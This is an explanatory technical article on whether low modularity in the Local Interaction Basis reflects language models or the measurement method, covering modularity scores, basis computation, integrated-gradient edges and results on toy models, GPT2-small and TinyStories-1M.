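# Does low modularity in interaction bases reflect the networks or the measurement?

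## What does it mean for a network to be modular in a given basis?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what computation a trained neural network performs from its internal numbers. This would be far easier if networks divided into modules, meaning groups of internal parts that interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, introduced a method designed to expose such groups. The method rewrites the activity of each layer along new axes, chosen so that an axis in one layer should affect only a few axes in the next. It partly worked on toy models. In a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, for instance, it sometimes produced modules that matched the separate frequencies the network uses to compute the sum. In two language models, GPT2-small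 and the much smaller TinyStories-1M, the interactions stayed fairly dense and the researchers found no evidence of modules. These language models may have no modules, or the method may have failed to find them.

Researchers are interested in modules because they could make a network easier to understand. GPT2-small carries its running state from layer to layer as 768 numbers, so there are 768 × 768, or about 590,000, possible interactions between two neighbouring layers. If the layers split into eight separate groups of 96, the count would drop to about 74,000, and a researcher could study each group separately. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) give much the same reason in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, that people can inspect the function of each module and then combine what they learn into an account of the whole. Some researchers prefer to train networks to be modular rather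 than search for modules afterwards. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) introduced a training method that places the neurons in a geometric space and penalizes each connection according to its length, which pushes the network towards local clusters.

### Axes and interaction graphs

For each input, a network layer of width d produces d numbers, called its activations. These are the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. Other axes can describe the same point equally well, using different coordinates. A basis is a set of axis directions that can describe every such point, with no direction redundant.

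Given a basis for each layer, one can draw an interaction graph in which every basis direction is a node. An edge joins a direction in one layer to a direction in the next, and its weight measures how strongly the first affects the second, averaged over many inputs.

A very small network is enough to show how much the picture depends on the axes. Take two neurons with activations a₁ and a₂ that feed two neurons in the next layer, with

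b₁ = 3a₁ and b₂ = a₂.

The graph has two edges, one of weight 3 and one of weight 1, and nothing joins them. Now turn the axes of both layers by 45 degrees. The new coordinates in the first layer are u₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and u₂ = (a₁ − a₂)/√2, and v₁ and v₂ come from b₁ and b₂ in the same way. Substitution gives

v₁ = 2u₁ + u₂ and v₂ = u₁ + 2u₂.

Both nodes in the first layer now affect both nodes in the second. The network still computes the same function, since every input leads to the same point in the next layer, but its two parts are no longer separate in this basis. A researcher who saw only this form would have to find the right rotation before seeing that the network consists of two independent parts. The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) is an attempt to find such a rotation automatically, from the statistics of the activations and the derivatives that link one layer to the next.

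Bushnaq and colleagues decided against using neurons as the basis because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. They saw two possible causes. The network might store its features (the properties of the input that it represents) along axes that don't line up with the neurons, in which case a rotation would recover them. Or it might store more features than it has axes, so that no rotation could recover them all.

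### More features than dimensions

A layer with only two neurons can illustrate the second possibility. Its activations are points in a plane. Suppose three arrows of length 1 start at the origin, 120 degrees apart, and each represents one feature. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activation is at the tip of the first arrow. Its projection onto each of the other two arrows is −½, which a unit that ignores negative values correctly reads as zero. If two features are active together, each with strength 1, the activation is the sum of their arrows, and its projection onto each of them is ½ instead of 1. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features, but with errors when features are active at the same time.

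Overlapping directions cause little interference when the features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs, because two features are then rarely active at once. Few sentences are about chess, for example, and few of those are also about tax law. Storing more sparse features than a layer has dimensions, along overlapping directions, is called superposition. A set of directions with more members than the space has dimensions, like the three arrows on the sheet, is overcomplete.

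Researchers usually recover such features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary can have many times more directions than the layer has neurons, and researchers treat each direction as a candidate feature.

Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately set superposition aside to avoid the added complexity. LIB assumes that a layer of width d holds at most d features. They also noted that some regions of the activation space could be in superposition and others not.

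### Scoring a division into modules

Network science had a measure for grouped graphs long before anyone applied it to language models. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, looked for natural divisions of a network into densely connected subgroups and proposed a number for how strong a given division is. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, treats that number, the modularity score Q, as a quantity to maximise over all possible divisions. In words, Q is the share of edge weight that falls inside the groups, minus the share that would fall there by chance. In symbols,

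Q = Σ [ L/m − (K/2m)² ],

where the sum runs over the groups, m is the total edge weight of the graph, L is the weight of the edges with both ends in the group, and K is the sum, over the nodes in the group, of all the edge weight attached to each node.

The squared term accounts for chance. If we cut every edge in half, leave each half attached to its node, and rejoin the halves at random, the probability that both ends of a random edge land in a given group is (K/2m)². This randomly rejoined graph is the score's null model.

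An example with eight nodes shows how Q behaves. Four nodes in one layer connect to four nodes in the next. Split each layer into two pairs, and match the pairs up so that they form two blocks of four nodes each. Edges inside a block have weight 1 and edges between blocks have weight w. There are 8 edges inside the blocks and 8 between them, so the total weight is 8 + 8w, and the share inside is 8/(8 + 8w), which is 1/(1 + w). Each block holds half of all the attached weight, so chance would put ¼ of the edges in each block, or ½ in all. Hence

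Q = 1/(1 + w) − ½.

Q is 0.5 when w = 0 and the blocks are separate, 0.3 when w = ¼, and zero when w = 1 and the graph is uniform. The maximum Q depends on the number of blocks, and is 1 − 1/k for k equal, fully separate blocks.

When we apply the same calculation to the two-neuron network above, the best division gives Q = 0.375 along the original axes and 0.17 along the rotated axes. The score therefore depends on both the network and the basis, and a low value can come from either.

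A graph of realistic size has too many possible divisions to try them all. Bushnaq and colleagues put the edge weights on a logarithmic scale, then used the Leiden algorithm, a fast search procedure that moves nodes between groups to raise Q. They acknowledged that Q was a proxy. They wanted to find parts of the graph that can be separated from the rest by removing only a few nodes, but they had no efficient way to compute that.

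### Sparse is one thing and modular another

Much of the evidence on LIB concerns interaction sparsity, meaning how few edges of the graph must be kept for the network to keep performing well. But a graph can be sparse without being modular. Two layers of eight nodes each, with 64 possible edges between them, are enough to show this.

If one node in the first layer connects to all eight nodes in the second and there are no other edges, the graph is very sparse, with only 8 of the 64 possible edges. A node like this, connected to most of the others, is called a hub. The graph has no modules: every edge touches the hub, so any group without it contains no edges, and no division of the graph scores above zero. If the 8 edges instead connect each node in the first layer to its own partner in the second, the graph is just as sparse, but Q is 0.875.

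A dense graph can also be modular. If the first four nodes of one layer each connect to all of the first four in the next, and the last four connect in the same way, the graph has half of all possible edges, four times as many as the hub graph. It still splits into two blocks with no edges between them, and Q is 0.5. Sparsity and modularity are separate properties, so a method can make interactions sparser without revealing any modules.

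### Modules among neurons

The search for modules began in the neuron basis, using the connection weights. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reported on small image classifiers after pruning (removing weak weights during training) had cut 90% of their connections. Each neuron was a node, and each weight's absolute value was the strength of an edge. The score was the normalised cut, which is related to Q, but lower values mean clearer clusters. The researchers compared each trained network with 320 copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. The trained networks were often more clusterable than all 320 copies, which is the source of the much-quoted figure that they are more clusterable than about 99.7% of comparable random networks.

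The results varied with the dataset and with the use of dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons. Without dropout, all ten networks trained on pictures of clothing were more clusterable than all of their shuffled copies, as were seven of ten trained on handwritten digits. Only one of ten was on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and five were less clusterable than all of their shuffled copies. With dropout, the counts were ten for clothing, ten for digits and nine for CIFAR-10. The margins were also small. The normalised cut divided by the number of clusters is roughly the proportion of a cluster's edge weight that leaves the cluster. For the digit networks without dropout, that proportion was 50%, against 51% for the shuffled copies. The 2020 paper called the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

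It was later marked as superseded by two papers. One is the 2021 study by Filan and colleagues, which distinguishes two meanings of "modular": whether a network divides well at all (absolute clusterability) and whether it divides better than a shuffled copy of itself (relative clusterability). Training usually improved absolute clusterability, while relative clusterability depended on the architecture and the training method. Mid-sized convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 were typically no more clusterable than their shuffles unless training had included both dropout and pruning. Large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffles. To study where clusters come from, Filan and colleagues also put two digits side by side in each image and made the label depend on their sum, so that a network could process the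 halves independently. The resulting networks were more clusterable relative to their shuffles than networks trained on pairs of digits from the same class, but not in absolute terms. The study tested only image classifiers.

A cluster of weights need not have a particular function, so *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) separates structural modularity, which is denser connection within groups than between them, from functional modularity. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested for function by deleting clusters and comparing the damage with that from deleting random groups of the same size in the same layer. An unusually large number of clusters were important. The effect of deleting a typical cluster varied by network, doing more harm than a random deletion in a large ImageNet network and less in a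 CIFAR-10 network. The neurons in a cluster also tended to respond strongly to the same synthetic image, which suggests related features, but the clusters almost never specialised in particular class labels.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, had argued that groups of neurons may be the wrong thing to look for, because two subtasks can share neurons while using different weights. They froze trained networks and learned which individual weights each subtask needed. In one test, a network had to add two separate pairs of numbers. After they removed the weights needed for the first sum, a feedforward network still got the second right 94% of the time, but the first only 20%. The network had in effect learned addition twice. The weights for the first sum were specialised, and so formed a functional module in the paper's sense, but one would expect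 a well-designed modular system to reuse the same weights for both sums.

Recent work has brought the neuron basis back for language models. A transformer's MLP blocks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the activations before this function would change the result. This encourages features to line up with neurons, and researchers call such a basis privileged. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 of these neurons were enough to reproduce almost perfectly how Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, which is about as sparse as circuits built from SAE features. When they used the outputs of the same blocks, where the basis is not privileged, the circuits were about a hundred times larger. These results concern sparsity on one task and don't show whether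 the model's neurons form groups.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), including LIB's lead author Lucius Bushnaq, searched directly for groups of neurons. They found the most influential neurons for each of ten million prompts in the same Llama model, linked neurons that were influential together more often than chance predicts, and ran the Leiden algorithm on the resulting graph. An edge means that two neurons matter for the same prompts, whether or not one acts on the other, so this is not an interaction graph. A community passed their causal test if removing it disturbed the model's prediction and keeping it while deleting nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers preserved the prediction. One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that begin with a vowel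 after "an". Communities passed the test for at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline, and for twelve or more layers on 3.3%. On the remaining 90% or so of prompts, the computation may be spread over too many neurons or the search may have missed the group, and Shilov and colleagues do not claim to know which.

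## How are an interaction basis and its graph computed?

To build an interaction graph with LIB, a researcher first finds new axes for each layer and then measures how strongly the axes of one layer affect those of the next. The axes come from two linear transformations. One uses only the activations. It drops directions along which a layer never varies and puts the rest on a common scale. The other uses derivatives to rotate the axes towards the directions that most affect the next layer. The two-neuron network above makes a convenient test. Along its turned axes it reads

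v₁ = 2u₁ + u₂ and v₂ = u₁ + 2u₂,

and a successful method should get back two separate edges, one of weight 3 and one of weight 1.

### Centring and whitening the activations

Let f(x) be the vector of activations that a layer produces on input x, and let μ be its average over n inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues begin with the Gram matrix of the centred activations,

G = (1/n) Σₓ (f(x) − μ)(f(x) − μ)ᵀ.

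The entry in row j and column k is the average product of the centred activations of neurons j and k. The diagonal therefore holds each neuron's variance, and the other entries show which neurons vary together. For any matrix of this kind there are perpendicular axes along which the off-diagonal entries vanish. In symbols,

G = Uᵀ D U,

where the rows of U are the new axes and D is a diagonal matrix holding the variance along each of them. These axes are the principal components, the directions of greatest activation variance. The layer's new coordinates are

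p(x) = D^(−1/2) U (f(x) − μ).

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the mean, rotates to the principal components, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. This division is impossible where the variance is zero, so LIB drops those directions. The default threshold in the code is 10⁻¹⁵, which removes only directions whose variance is effectively zero.

The remaining coordinates are now white, meaning that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. They stay white when rotated, so the next transformation can rotate them without undoing this one. Whitening also deliberately removes differences in variance between directions, because a direction can vary a lot without affecting anything later in the network. The PCA basis used as the baseline in the experiments is computed only up to this point.

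Suppose that a₁ and a₂ in the test network are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1. The same then holds for u₁ and u₂, so G is the identity matrix and whitening changes nothing. The activations alone do not show that the axes need to be rotated by 45 degrees.

### Rotating towards what the next layer uses

The hint comes from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives between the layers. Let h′ stand for the LIB coordinates of the next layer, and suppose for the moment that they are already known. On input x the Jacobian has the entries

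Jᵢⱼ(x) = ∂h′ᵢ/∂pⱼ,

the rate at which coordinate i of the next layer changes with whitened coordinate j of this one. In a nonlinear network these rates differ from input to input. LIB combines them into a single matrix,

M = (1/n) Σₓ J(x)ᵀ J(x).

M gives the squared length of the shift in the next layer's coordinates when we take a small step from p in some direction, averaged over the inputs. The eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which a step of fixed size changes the next layer most. If an eigenvalue is zero, a small step along its eigenvector doesn't change the next layer for any input in the data. Stacking all the Jacobians into one matrix and computing its right singular vectors gives the same axes. With 1,000 inputs and 60 coordinates in the next layer, that matrix has 60,000 rows.

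Writing M = Vᵀ Λ V, with the eigenvectors in the rows of V and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of Λ, the LIB coordinates of the layer are

h(x) = Λ^(1/2) V p(x).

This formula rotates the whitened coordinates to the eigenvectors of M and multiplies each one by the square root of its eigenvalue. Directions with near-zero eigenvalues drop out. Every whitened coordinate had variance 1, so the variance of a LIB coordinate equals its eigenvalue and reflects its effect on the next layer instead of its original spread.

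In the test network the Jacobian is the same for every input, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying its transpose by itself gives

M = [5 4; 4 5],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 9, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1. Rotating to them and multiplying by 3 and 1 gives

h₁ = 3(u₁ + u₂)/√2 = 3a₁ and h₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 = a₂.

LIB has found the original neurons again, with the more influential one scaled up by 3.

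### Working backwards from the output

Each layer's basis depends on the basis of the layer after it, so Bushnaq and colleagues start at the final layer and work back to the input. In the final layer, they only centre the activations and rotate them to their principal components, without rescaling.

At each step of the recursion, M sums squared changes over all coordinates of the next layer, so rotating those coordinates leaves the sum unchanged. The factors in Λ^(1/2) do change it, because they give more weight to changes along influential directions. A direction that affects the next layer only through coordinates already dropped there gets an eigenvalue of zero and is dropped too.

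In an earlier, global variant, M contains the derivatives of the final layer's coordinates instead of the next layer's. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) derived this variant from degeneracy, the freedom to change a network's parameters without changing what it computes. If a layer's activations have no component along a certain direction on any input, the weights that multiply this component have no effect and could take any value. There is one such weight for each neuron in the next layer. Something similar happens when changes along a direction never reach the output. A basis without these directions leaves out the idle weights, so it should give a clearer picture of the computation.

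The theory paper looks for such directions using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of a loss with respect to all the parameters. The loss is the squared difference between the outputs of the altered network and those of the original. Directions in which the parameters can change while the loss stays flat have zero eigenvalues. The full Hessian is far too large to use directly, so the paper assumes that activations and derivatives can be averaged separately, and that the Hessian's eigenvectors mostly stay within single layers. Each layer's part then splits into the Gram matrix of its activations and a Gram matrix of output derivatives. The interaction basis diagonalises both the activation Gram matrix and a matrix M, which carries the derivatives one step further back through the weights. The paper acknowledges that both assumptions are strong, although other researchers have used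 them with some success.

Switching to the next layer's derivatives reduced the compute the method needs and let it directly target the interactions between neighbouring layers. The two bases seem to give similar results in practice. In one of the modular addition transformers, keeping accuracy above 99.9% took 131 edges across the attention layer and 82 across the MLP layer in the global basis, compared with 133 and 82 in the local basis.

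### Measuring the edges

With a basis for every layer, the next task is to put a number on the influence of coordinate j in one layer on coordinate i in the next. A derivative alone won't do. It describes the effect of a small change at one point, and it takes no account of how large the coordinate actually is. Bushnaq and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method that originated in economics as a way of dividing a shared cost. On input x the attribution is

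Aᵢⱼ(x) = hⱼ(x) · ∫₀¹ (∂h′ᵢ/∂hⱼ at the point α·h(x)) dα.

The integral averages the derivative along a straight line from zero to the layer's actual activations. Multiplying this average sensitivity by hⱼ(x) turns it into a contribution.

A product of two coordinates shows why the path matters. Suppose the output is h₁h₂, with h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 3, so its value is 6. The derivative with respect to h₁ is h₂, which rises from 0 to 3 along the line and averages 1.5. The attribution to h₁ is therefore 2 × 1.5 = 3. The attribution to h₂ is also 3, so the two add up to the output. Using only the derivative at the endpoint would give each coordinate 6, for a total of twice the output. Attention layers multiply quantities in this way. In an MLP layer with the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, the derivative is constant along the line, so the derivative at the endpoint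 is enough. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the endpoint derivative for GELU, the smoother function in GPT2-small, where it is only approximate.

Apollo Research's *Interpretability* justifies this method by listing properties that an attribution should have. Two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions. The attributions should add up to the output. An input that the output doesn't depend on should get zero attribution, and the attributions for a weighted sum of outputs should be the weighted sum of their attributions. Many paths from the baseline to the activations satisfy these four conditions. The post adds a fifth, that an axis pointing exactly along the activation vector should receive the whole attribution, and sketches a proof that only the straight line satisfies all five.

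That justification is only as strong as the list of axioms. According to the post itself, people disagree about which axioms are common sense, and one reader objected in the comments that attributions needn't add up to the output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) shows that more than one set of axioms singles out the method. The baseline is also a free choice. LIB uses zero, but Apollo Research had no principled argument for zero over, say, the average activation.

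An attribution belongs to one input, whereas the graph needs one weight for each pair of coordinates. LIB takes the root mean square over the data:

Eᵢⱼ = √[ (1/n) Σₓ Aᵢⱼ(x)² ].

A plain average would let positive and negative effects cancel. If coordinate j raises coordinate i by 2 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average is 0 and the edge would vanish, whereas the root mean square is 2. The root mean square also gives extra weight to rare, strong effects. An attribution of 10 on one input in a hundred, and 0 on the others, gives an edge of 1, while the average of the absolute values would be 0.1. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the root mean square as the simplest option that avoids cancellation and left others for future work. The code library, *rib (LIB)*, contains four formulas for the basis and two for the edges, some of them with known faults. Its documentation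 describes the combination of Jacobian basis and squared attributions as the "most up-to-date and possibly correct version".

In the test network, the final layer's coordinates are 3a₁ and a₂, the same as the previous layer's, so each depends on its match in that layer with slope 1 and does not depend on the other. The root mean squares of 3a₁ and a₂ are 3 and 1, so the graph again has two separate edges, of weight 3 and weight 1.

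### Fitting a transformer into the scheme

The method assumes that each layer is a function of the one before and that zero input gives zero output. Transformers as usually written satisfy neither condition, so Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote them without changing what they compute.

LIB handles biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums, by giving each activation vector an extra entry that always equals 1. The biases become the weights on that entry. Subtracting the mean also becomes a linear operation, since the mean is a multiple of the constant entry. LIB leaves this entry out of the rotations.

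A transformer's attention and MLP blocks add their results to a running state called the residual stream. At any depth, some information is in the stream and some may be inside a block. Bushnaq and colleagues concatenate the two into a single vector and treat the stream as an input that each layer also copies to its output. Every path from the model's input to its output then passes through each of these vectors.

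Layer normalisation rescales all the entries of the stream by a common factor that depends on their variance. Every input entry affects the variance, and the variance affects every output entry, so a naive graph would connect everything to everything, which would make any modules harder to find. The researchers therefore split the operation into two steps. The first computes the variance and appends it as an extra node, which takes no part in the LIB transformations, and the second uses it to rescale the other entries. If the 768 entries of GPT2-small's stream otherwise pass straight through, each step has 1,536 edges, for a total of about 3,000 instead of 590,000. However, the variance node connects to nearly everything. Each transformer block has six sets of edges: one across attention, one across the MLP, and four across its two layer normalisations.

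Text adds another complication, because a transformer has a separate activation vector at each token (a word or piece of a word). Whitening treats tokens as additional data points. Attention, however, moves information between positions, so the derivatives have to cover every pair of them. With T tokens in a sequence and Jₛₜ(x) for the Jacobian from position t in one layer to position s in the next,

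M = (1/nT) Σₓ Σₛ Σₜ Jₛₜ(x)ᵀ Jₛₜ(x).

All positions share the same basis. For an edge, LIB adds up the attributions from every source position t to a given position s, squares the total, and then averages over s and over the sequences:

Eᵢⱼ = √[ (1/nT) Σₓ Σₛ (Σₜ Aᵢⱼ,ₛₜ(x))² ].

Squaring keeps attributions from cancelling across target positions and across sequences. Attributions from different source positions to the same target can still cancel, because the formula adds them with their signs.

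Each GPT2-small sequence had 1,024 tokens, or about a million pairs of positions. To avoid computing them all, Bushnaq and colleagues used stochastic sources, a technique from particle physics. They give each target position a random sign, add up the signed outputs, and differentiate the sum. For example, if two positions have derivatives 3 and 1, the exact sum of squares is 9 + 1 = 10. The signed sum is ±4 if the signs agree and ±2 if they don't, so its square is 16 or 4, which averages 10. The estimate is noisy for one sequence but correct on average, and the amount of computation grows with the sequence length T instead of T².

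One random draw per sequence was enough in all their experiments. Across an MLP layer, where positions don't affect one another, a single draw gives M exactly. Across attention, the error was usually small compared with the error from using a limited amount of text, so they preferred to use computing time for more sequences rather than more draws. Random draws worked badly for the sum over the next layer's coordinates, so they computed that sum in full. For GPT2-small, they whitened with 50,000 sequences, but computing time limited them to 500 for the Jacobians, which took around 24 hours on an A100 data-centre GPU.

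### Removing edges and finding groups

An edge weight estimates influence, and deleting edges can test that estimate. To remove the edge from coordinate j to coordinate i, the researchers run the layer once with j set to zero and keep only the result for i. Because LIB coordinates are centred, setting j to zero replaces it with its average value. They then run the layer with nothing removed, keep the results for all other coordinates, and pass the combined results through the rest of the network. Removing many edges at once takes a separate run of the layer for each target coordinate that needs a different set of inputs, so a target layer with 768 coordinates can need 768 runs.

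To measure interaction sparsity, Bushnaq and colleagues find the largest number of edges between two layers that they can delete, starting with the lowest weights, while the network's performance stays within a fixed limit. They use bisection, repeatedly halving the range of possible cut-offs, which takes about 20 rounds for 590,000 edges. The modular addition network had to keep at least 99.9% accuracy, and the image classifiers could lose at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. For the language models, the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, could rise by up to 0.1. The researchers called this increase relatively large and the threshold arbitrary, chosen only to compare LIB with PCA.

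The count of remaining edges depends on how the edges are ranked. If a small edge matters, the test must keep it and every larger edge, including some the network could do without, so the count can overstate how many interactions are necessary. Deleting edges also puts the next layer into states it may never reach in normal use. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged both problems.

Before running the Leiden algorithm, they put the edge weights on a logarithmic scale, using the smallest edge that the ablation test had to keep as the reference point.

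### What is proved and what is assumed

The firmest result is for deep linear networks, which consist only of matrix multiplications. Bushnaq and colleagues prove in the theory paper that LIB diagonalises every layer of these networks, so that each coordinate affects exactly one coordinate in the next layer. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, meaning that suitable rotations of its input and output make it diagonal. Let W be the last weight matrix, written in whitened input coordinates. The Gram matrix of the outputs is then WWᵀ, whose eigenvectors are the required output axes, and M is WᵀW, whose eigenvectors are the required input axes. LIB computes both sets of eigenvectors. Repeating the argument backwards through the network shows that all layers end up with identical coordinates, as they did in the test network. For simplicity, the proof leaves out the centring of the activations.

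This guarantee holds for every linear network, including those whose original weights connect every neuron in one layer to every neuron in the next. But the axes may not be the ones a person would choose. If a₁ and a₂ in the test network were correlated, LIB would still return two separate edges, but each would join mixtures of the two neurons.

The theory paper also shows that the interaction basis doesn't depend on the starting coordinates. Stretching or skewing a layer's axes, and adjusting the weights to compensate, leaves the basis unchanged except that some axes may be reversed. This is because whitening undoes everything except a rotation, and the eigenvectors of M rotate along with it. The result holds for nonlinear networks too, but it fails when M has repeated eigenvalues, since any rotation among the tied directions is then equally valid. PCA does depend on the starting coordinates,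 because stretching one neuron's axis can change the direction of greatest variance.

There is no proof that LIB gives the sparsest possible interactions in networks with nonlinear layers. For a single input, the singular vectors of the Jacobian always give the sparsest interactions. But the Jacobian differs across the inputs in a dataset, and LIB has to use the same basis for all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the eigenvectors of M as a guess at the best compromise, inspired by a standard extension of the singular value decomposition to arrays with more than two dimensions.

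They also assume that most of a network's degeneracy comes from activations and derivatives that do not span their full spaces. The theory paper identified another source, groups of ReLU neurons that are always on or off together, which LIB does not use. Finally, they assume a basis that is not overcomplete, partly for simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues explained on Apollo's website that they also wanted to make a bet that did not depend on the same ideas as other research in the field.

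## What did the measurements on toy models and language models show?

Bushnaq and colleagues compared LIB with the PCA basis on small transformers that add numbers, small image classifiers and the two language models. LIB starts from PCA, so any difference between the two comes from the Jacobian step. PCA is a fairly weak baseline, and the researchers themselves called it minimal. They also reported a subjective impression that the features found by sparse autoencoders were easier to interpret than LIB directions.

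### Addition modulo 113

The researchers trained five single-block transformers on the arithmetic task, each with a different random seed. Each network receives two numbers x and y between 0 and 112 and has to output the remainder when x + y is divided by 113. The researchers used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs to train the networks and compute the bases, and kept the rest for testing. All five networks reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test pairs.

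The task suits a test of LIB because other researchers had already worked out how transformers usually solve it. The network represents the numbers as waves and combines them so that the score for each candidate answer a follows

cos(2πk(x + y − a)/113),

where k is a whole number called the frequency. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a is the correct answer. A single frequency leaves very little margin, however. With k = 49, an answer that is too high by 30 still scores 0.998. Networks therefore add up several frequencies. If we add k = 38 and k = 36 with equal weights, the correct answer scores 3 and the answer that is too high by 30 scores about 0.91. The computations for different frequencies should hardly interact, so one would hope to find a separate module for each.

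LIB dropped more useless directions than PCA. In each network, the researchers looked at the first 25 directions between the attention layer and the MLP layer, and counted those with incoming edges but no outgoing ones, which later parts of the network don't seem to use. They reported 14 of these out of 125 for PCA and 3 out of 125 for LIB, though the PCA directions they list add up to 15, six of them from one network. They counted by eye and expected some false positives. PCA also kept many unused directions in the last layer before the output. The researchers considered LIB's advantage there trivial in a sense, because one could simply run PCA after the final matrix multiplication.

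The LIB directions were not clearly easier to interpret than the PCA directions. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much of each direction's variance a single wave could account for, then counted how many of the ten most important directions in each layer passed 90%. In four of the networks, the totals were 14, 13, 18 and 16 for LIB and 16, 13, 18 and 16 for PCA. In the fifth, LIB had 13 and PCA had 5. The researchers treated that network as an outlier and concluded that LIB had no consistent advantage.

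The edge-ablation test counted the edges needed to keep accuracy above 99.9%. LIB needed fewer than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP layer in only three. If the two bases were equally good, LIB would do better in all five by chance about once in 32 tries, while three out of five is about what chance would produce. The graphs were very sparse. One network's graph had 133 edges across attention, less than 1% of the 16,384 possible between two layers of 128 directions.

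Modules appeared clearly in one of the five networks, which the researchers chose because its graph was the simplest. They lowered the resolution of the Leiden search from its default of 1 to 0.5, which favours fewer, larger groups. The modules then mostly separated the network's most important frequencies, 49, 38 and 36. The groups in the other networks were less clear-cut, and the researchers concluded that their modularity algorithm did not work reliably.

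This weakens any negative result from the same procedure on a language model. In modular addition, a researcher knows which groups to look for and can adjust the resolution until they appear, but nobody knows which groups to look for in GPT2-small. The search also gave blurred results even in networks where there are good reasons to expect separate parts.

### Image classifiers

The second set of toy models was also five networks with different seeds, this time classifying the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten categories. Each network had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and no convolutions. The researchers did not adapt LIB to convolutional networks. The five networks reached between 46.6% and 48.4% accuracy, compared with about 41% for logistic regression on the raw pixels and about 87% for a basic convolutional network. The researchers expected networks this weak to rely on crude cues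 such as hue and brightness.

LIB had its most consistent advantage here, needing fewer edges than PCA between every pair of layers in all five networks. About 25 edges per pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, although there are 3,600 possible edges between the two hidden layers. The researchers noted that the graph still looked somewhat dense when they drew it. A dense-looking drawing is therefore poor evidence that a network needs most of its edges, which is also relevant to GPT2-small.

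The drawing also showed a path of thick edges running through the whole network, with one direction in each layer. These directions distinguished animals from vehicles. The researchers measured how well using the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random picture from one category scores higher than a random picture from the other. Summing the network's output probabilities for the animal and vehicle classes gave an AUROC of 0.946, and the path's direction in the final layer reached 0.932 by itself. PCA spread the same distinction over several directions.

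The animal or vehicle label accounted for only 54% of this direction's variance. The rest could have been noise, or the direction could also have encoded something else. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the direction's value on each picture with its average for the correct category, which raised accuracy on all ten classes from 47.6% to 54.6%. The replacement gives the network part of the answer, so some improvement is expected if the direction carries the distinction. It also removes the remaining 46% of the variance, and the gain suggests that most of this was noise.

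This is the best example of LIB working as intended. A person can follow the circuit from the pixels to the output, which would have been harder with PCA. But the circuit is a chain of single directions, and the researchers did not report dividing these graphs into modules, so the CIFAR-10 results mainly concern sparsity and interpretability.

### Edge counts in the language models

GPT2-small has 12 blocks, a width of 768 and 85 million parameters. TinyStories-1M has 8 blocks, a width of 64 and one million parameters. Both were already trained, so the researchers only had to compute the bases and graphs.

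In GPT2-small, removing between 80% and 95% of the edges across attention and MLP layers raised the loss by 0.1 in both bases. With 768 directions on each side, this leaves roughly 29,000 to 118,000 edges per layer, or an average of 38 to 154 incoming edges for every direction in the next layer, which is far too many to follow by hand. The 0.1 rise in loss is not small either, because it means that the geometric mean of the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 10%.

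These edge counts are weak evidence about modules, however. The imagined GPT2-small with eight separate groups of 96 directions would have about 74,000 edges per layer, or 12.5% of all possible edges, which is well within the measured range. A graph without any groups could have the same number of edges.

The researchers could remove slightly more edges with LIB than with PCA, but they called the results noisy. LIB tended to do better in some of the early attention layers and in most of the MLP layers. The researchers gave less weight to the layer normalisation steps, which were very sparse in both bases, with mostly one-to-one connections. The comparison between the bases at these steps gave very different results for the two models.

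In TinyStories-1M, LIB was sparser than PCA across all attention and MLP layers. The researchers suggested that LIB may work better on smaller models, or that it may have benefited from computing the Jacobians on 50,000 sequences instead of 500. They didn't try a larger dataset on GPT2-small, arguing that even a gain like the one in TinyStories-1M, such as removing 90% of the edges instead of 80%, would leave the graph too dense for their purposes. By the same arithmetic as above, removing 90% would leave about 59,000 edges per layer. They also tried the earlier global variant of the basis on TinyStories-1M, with similar results.

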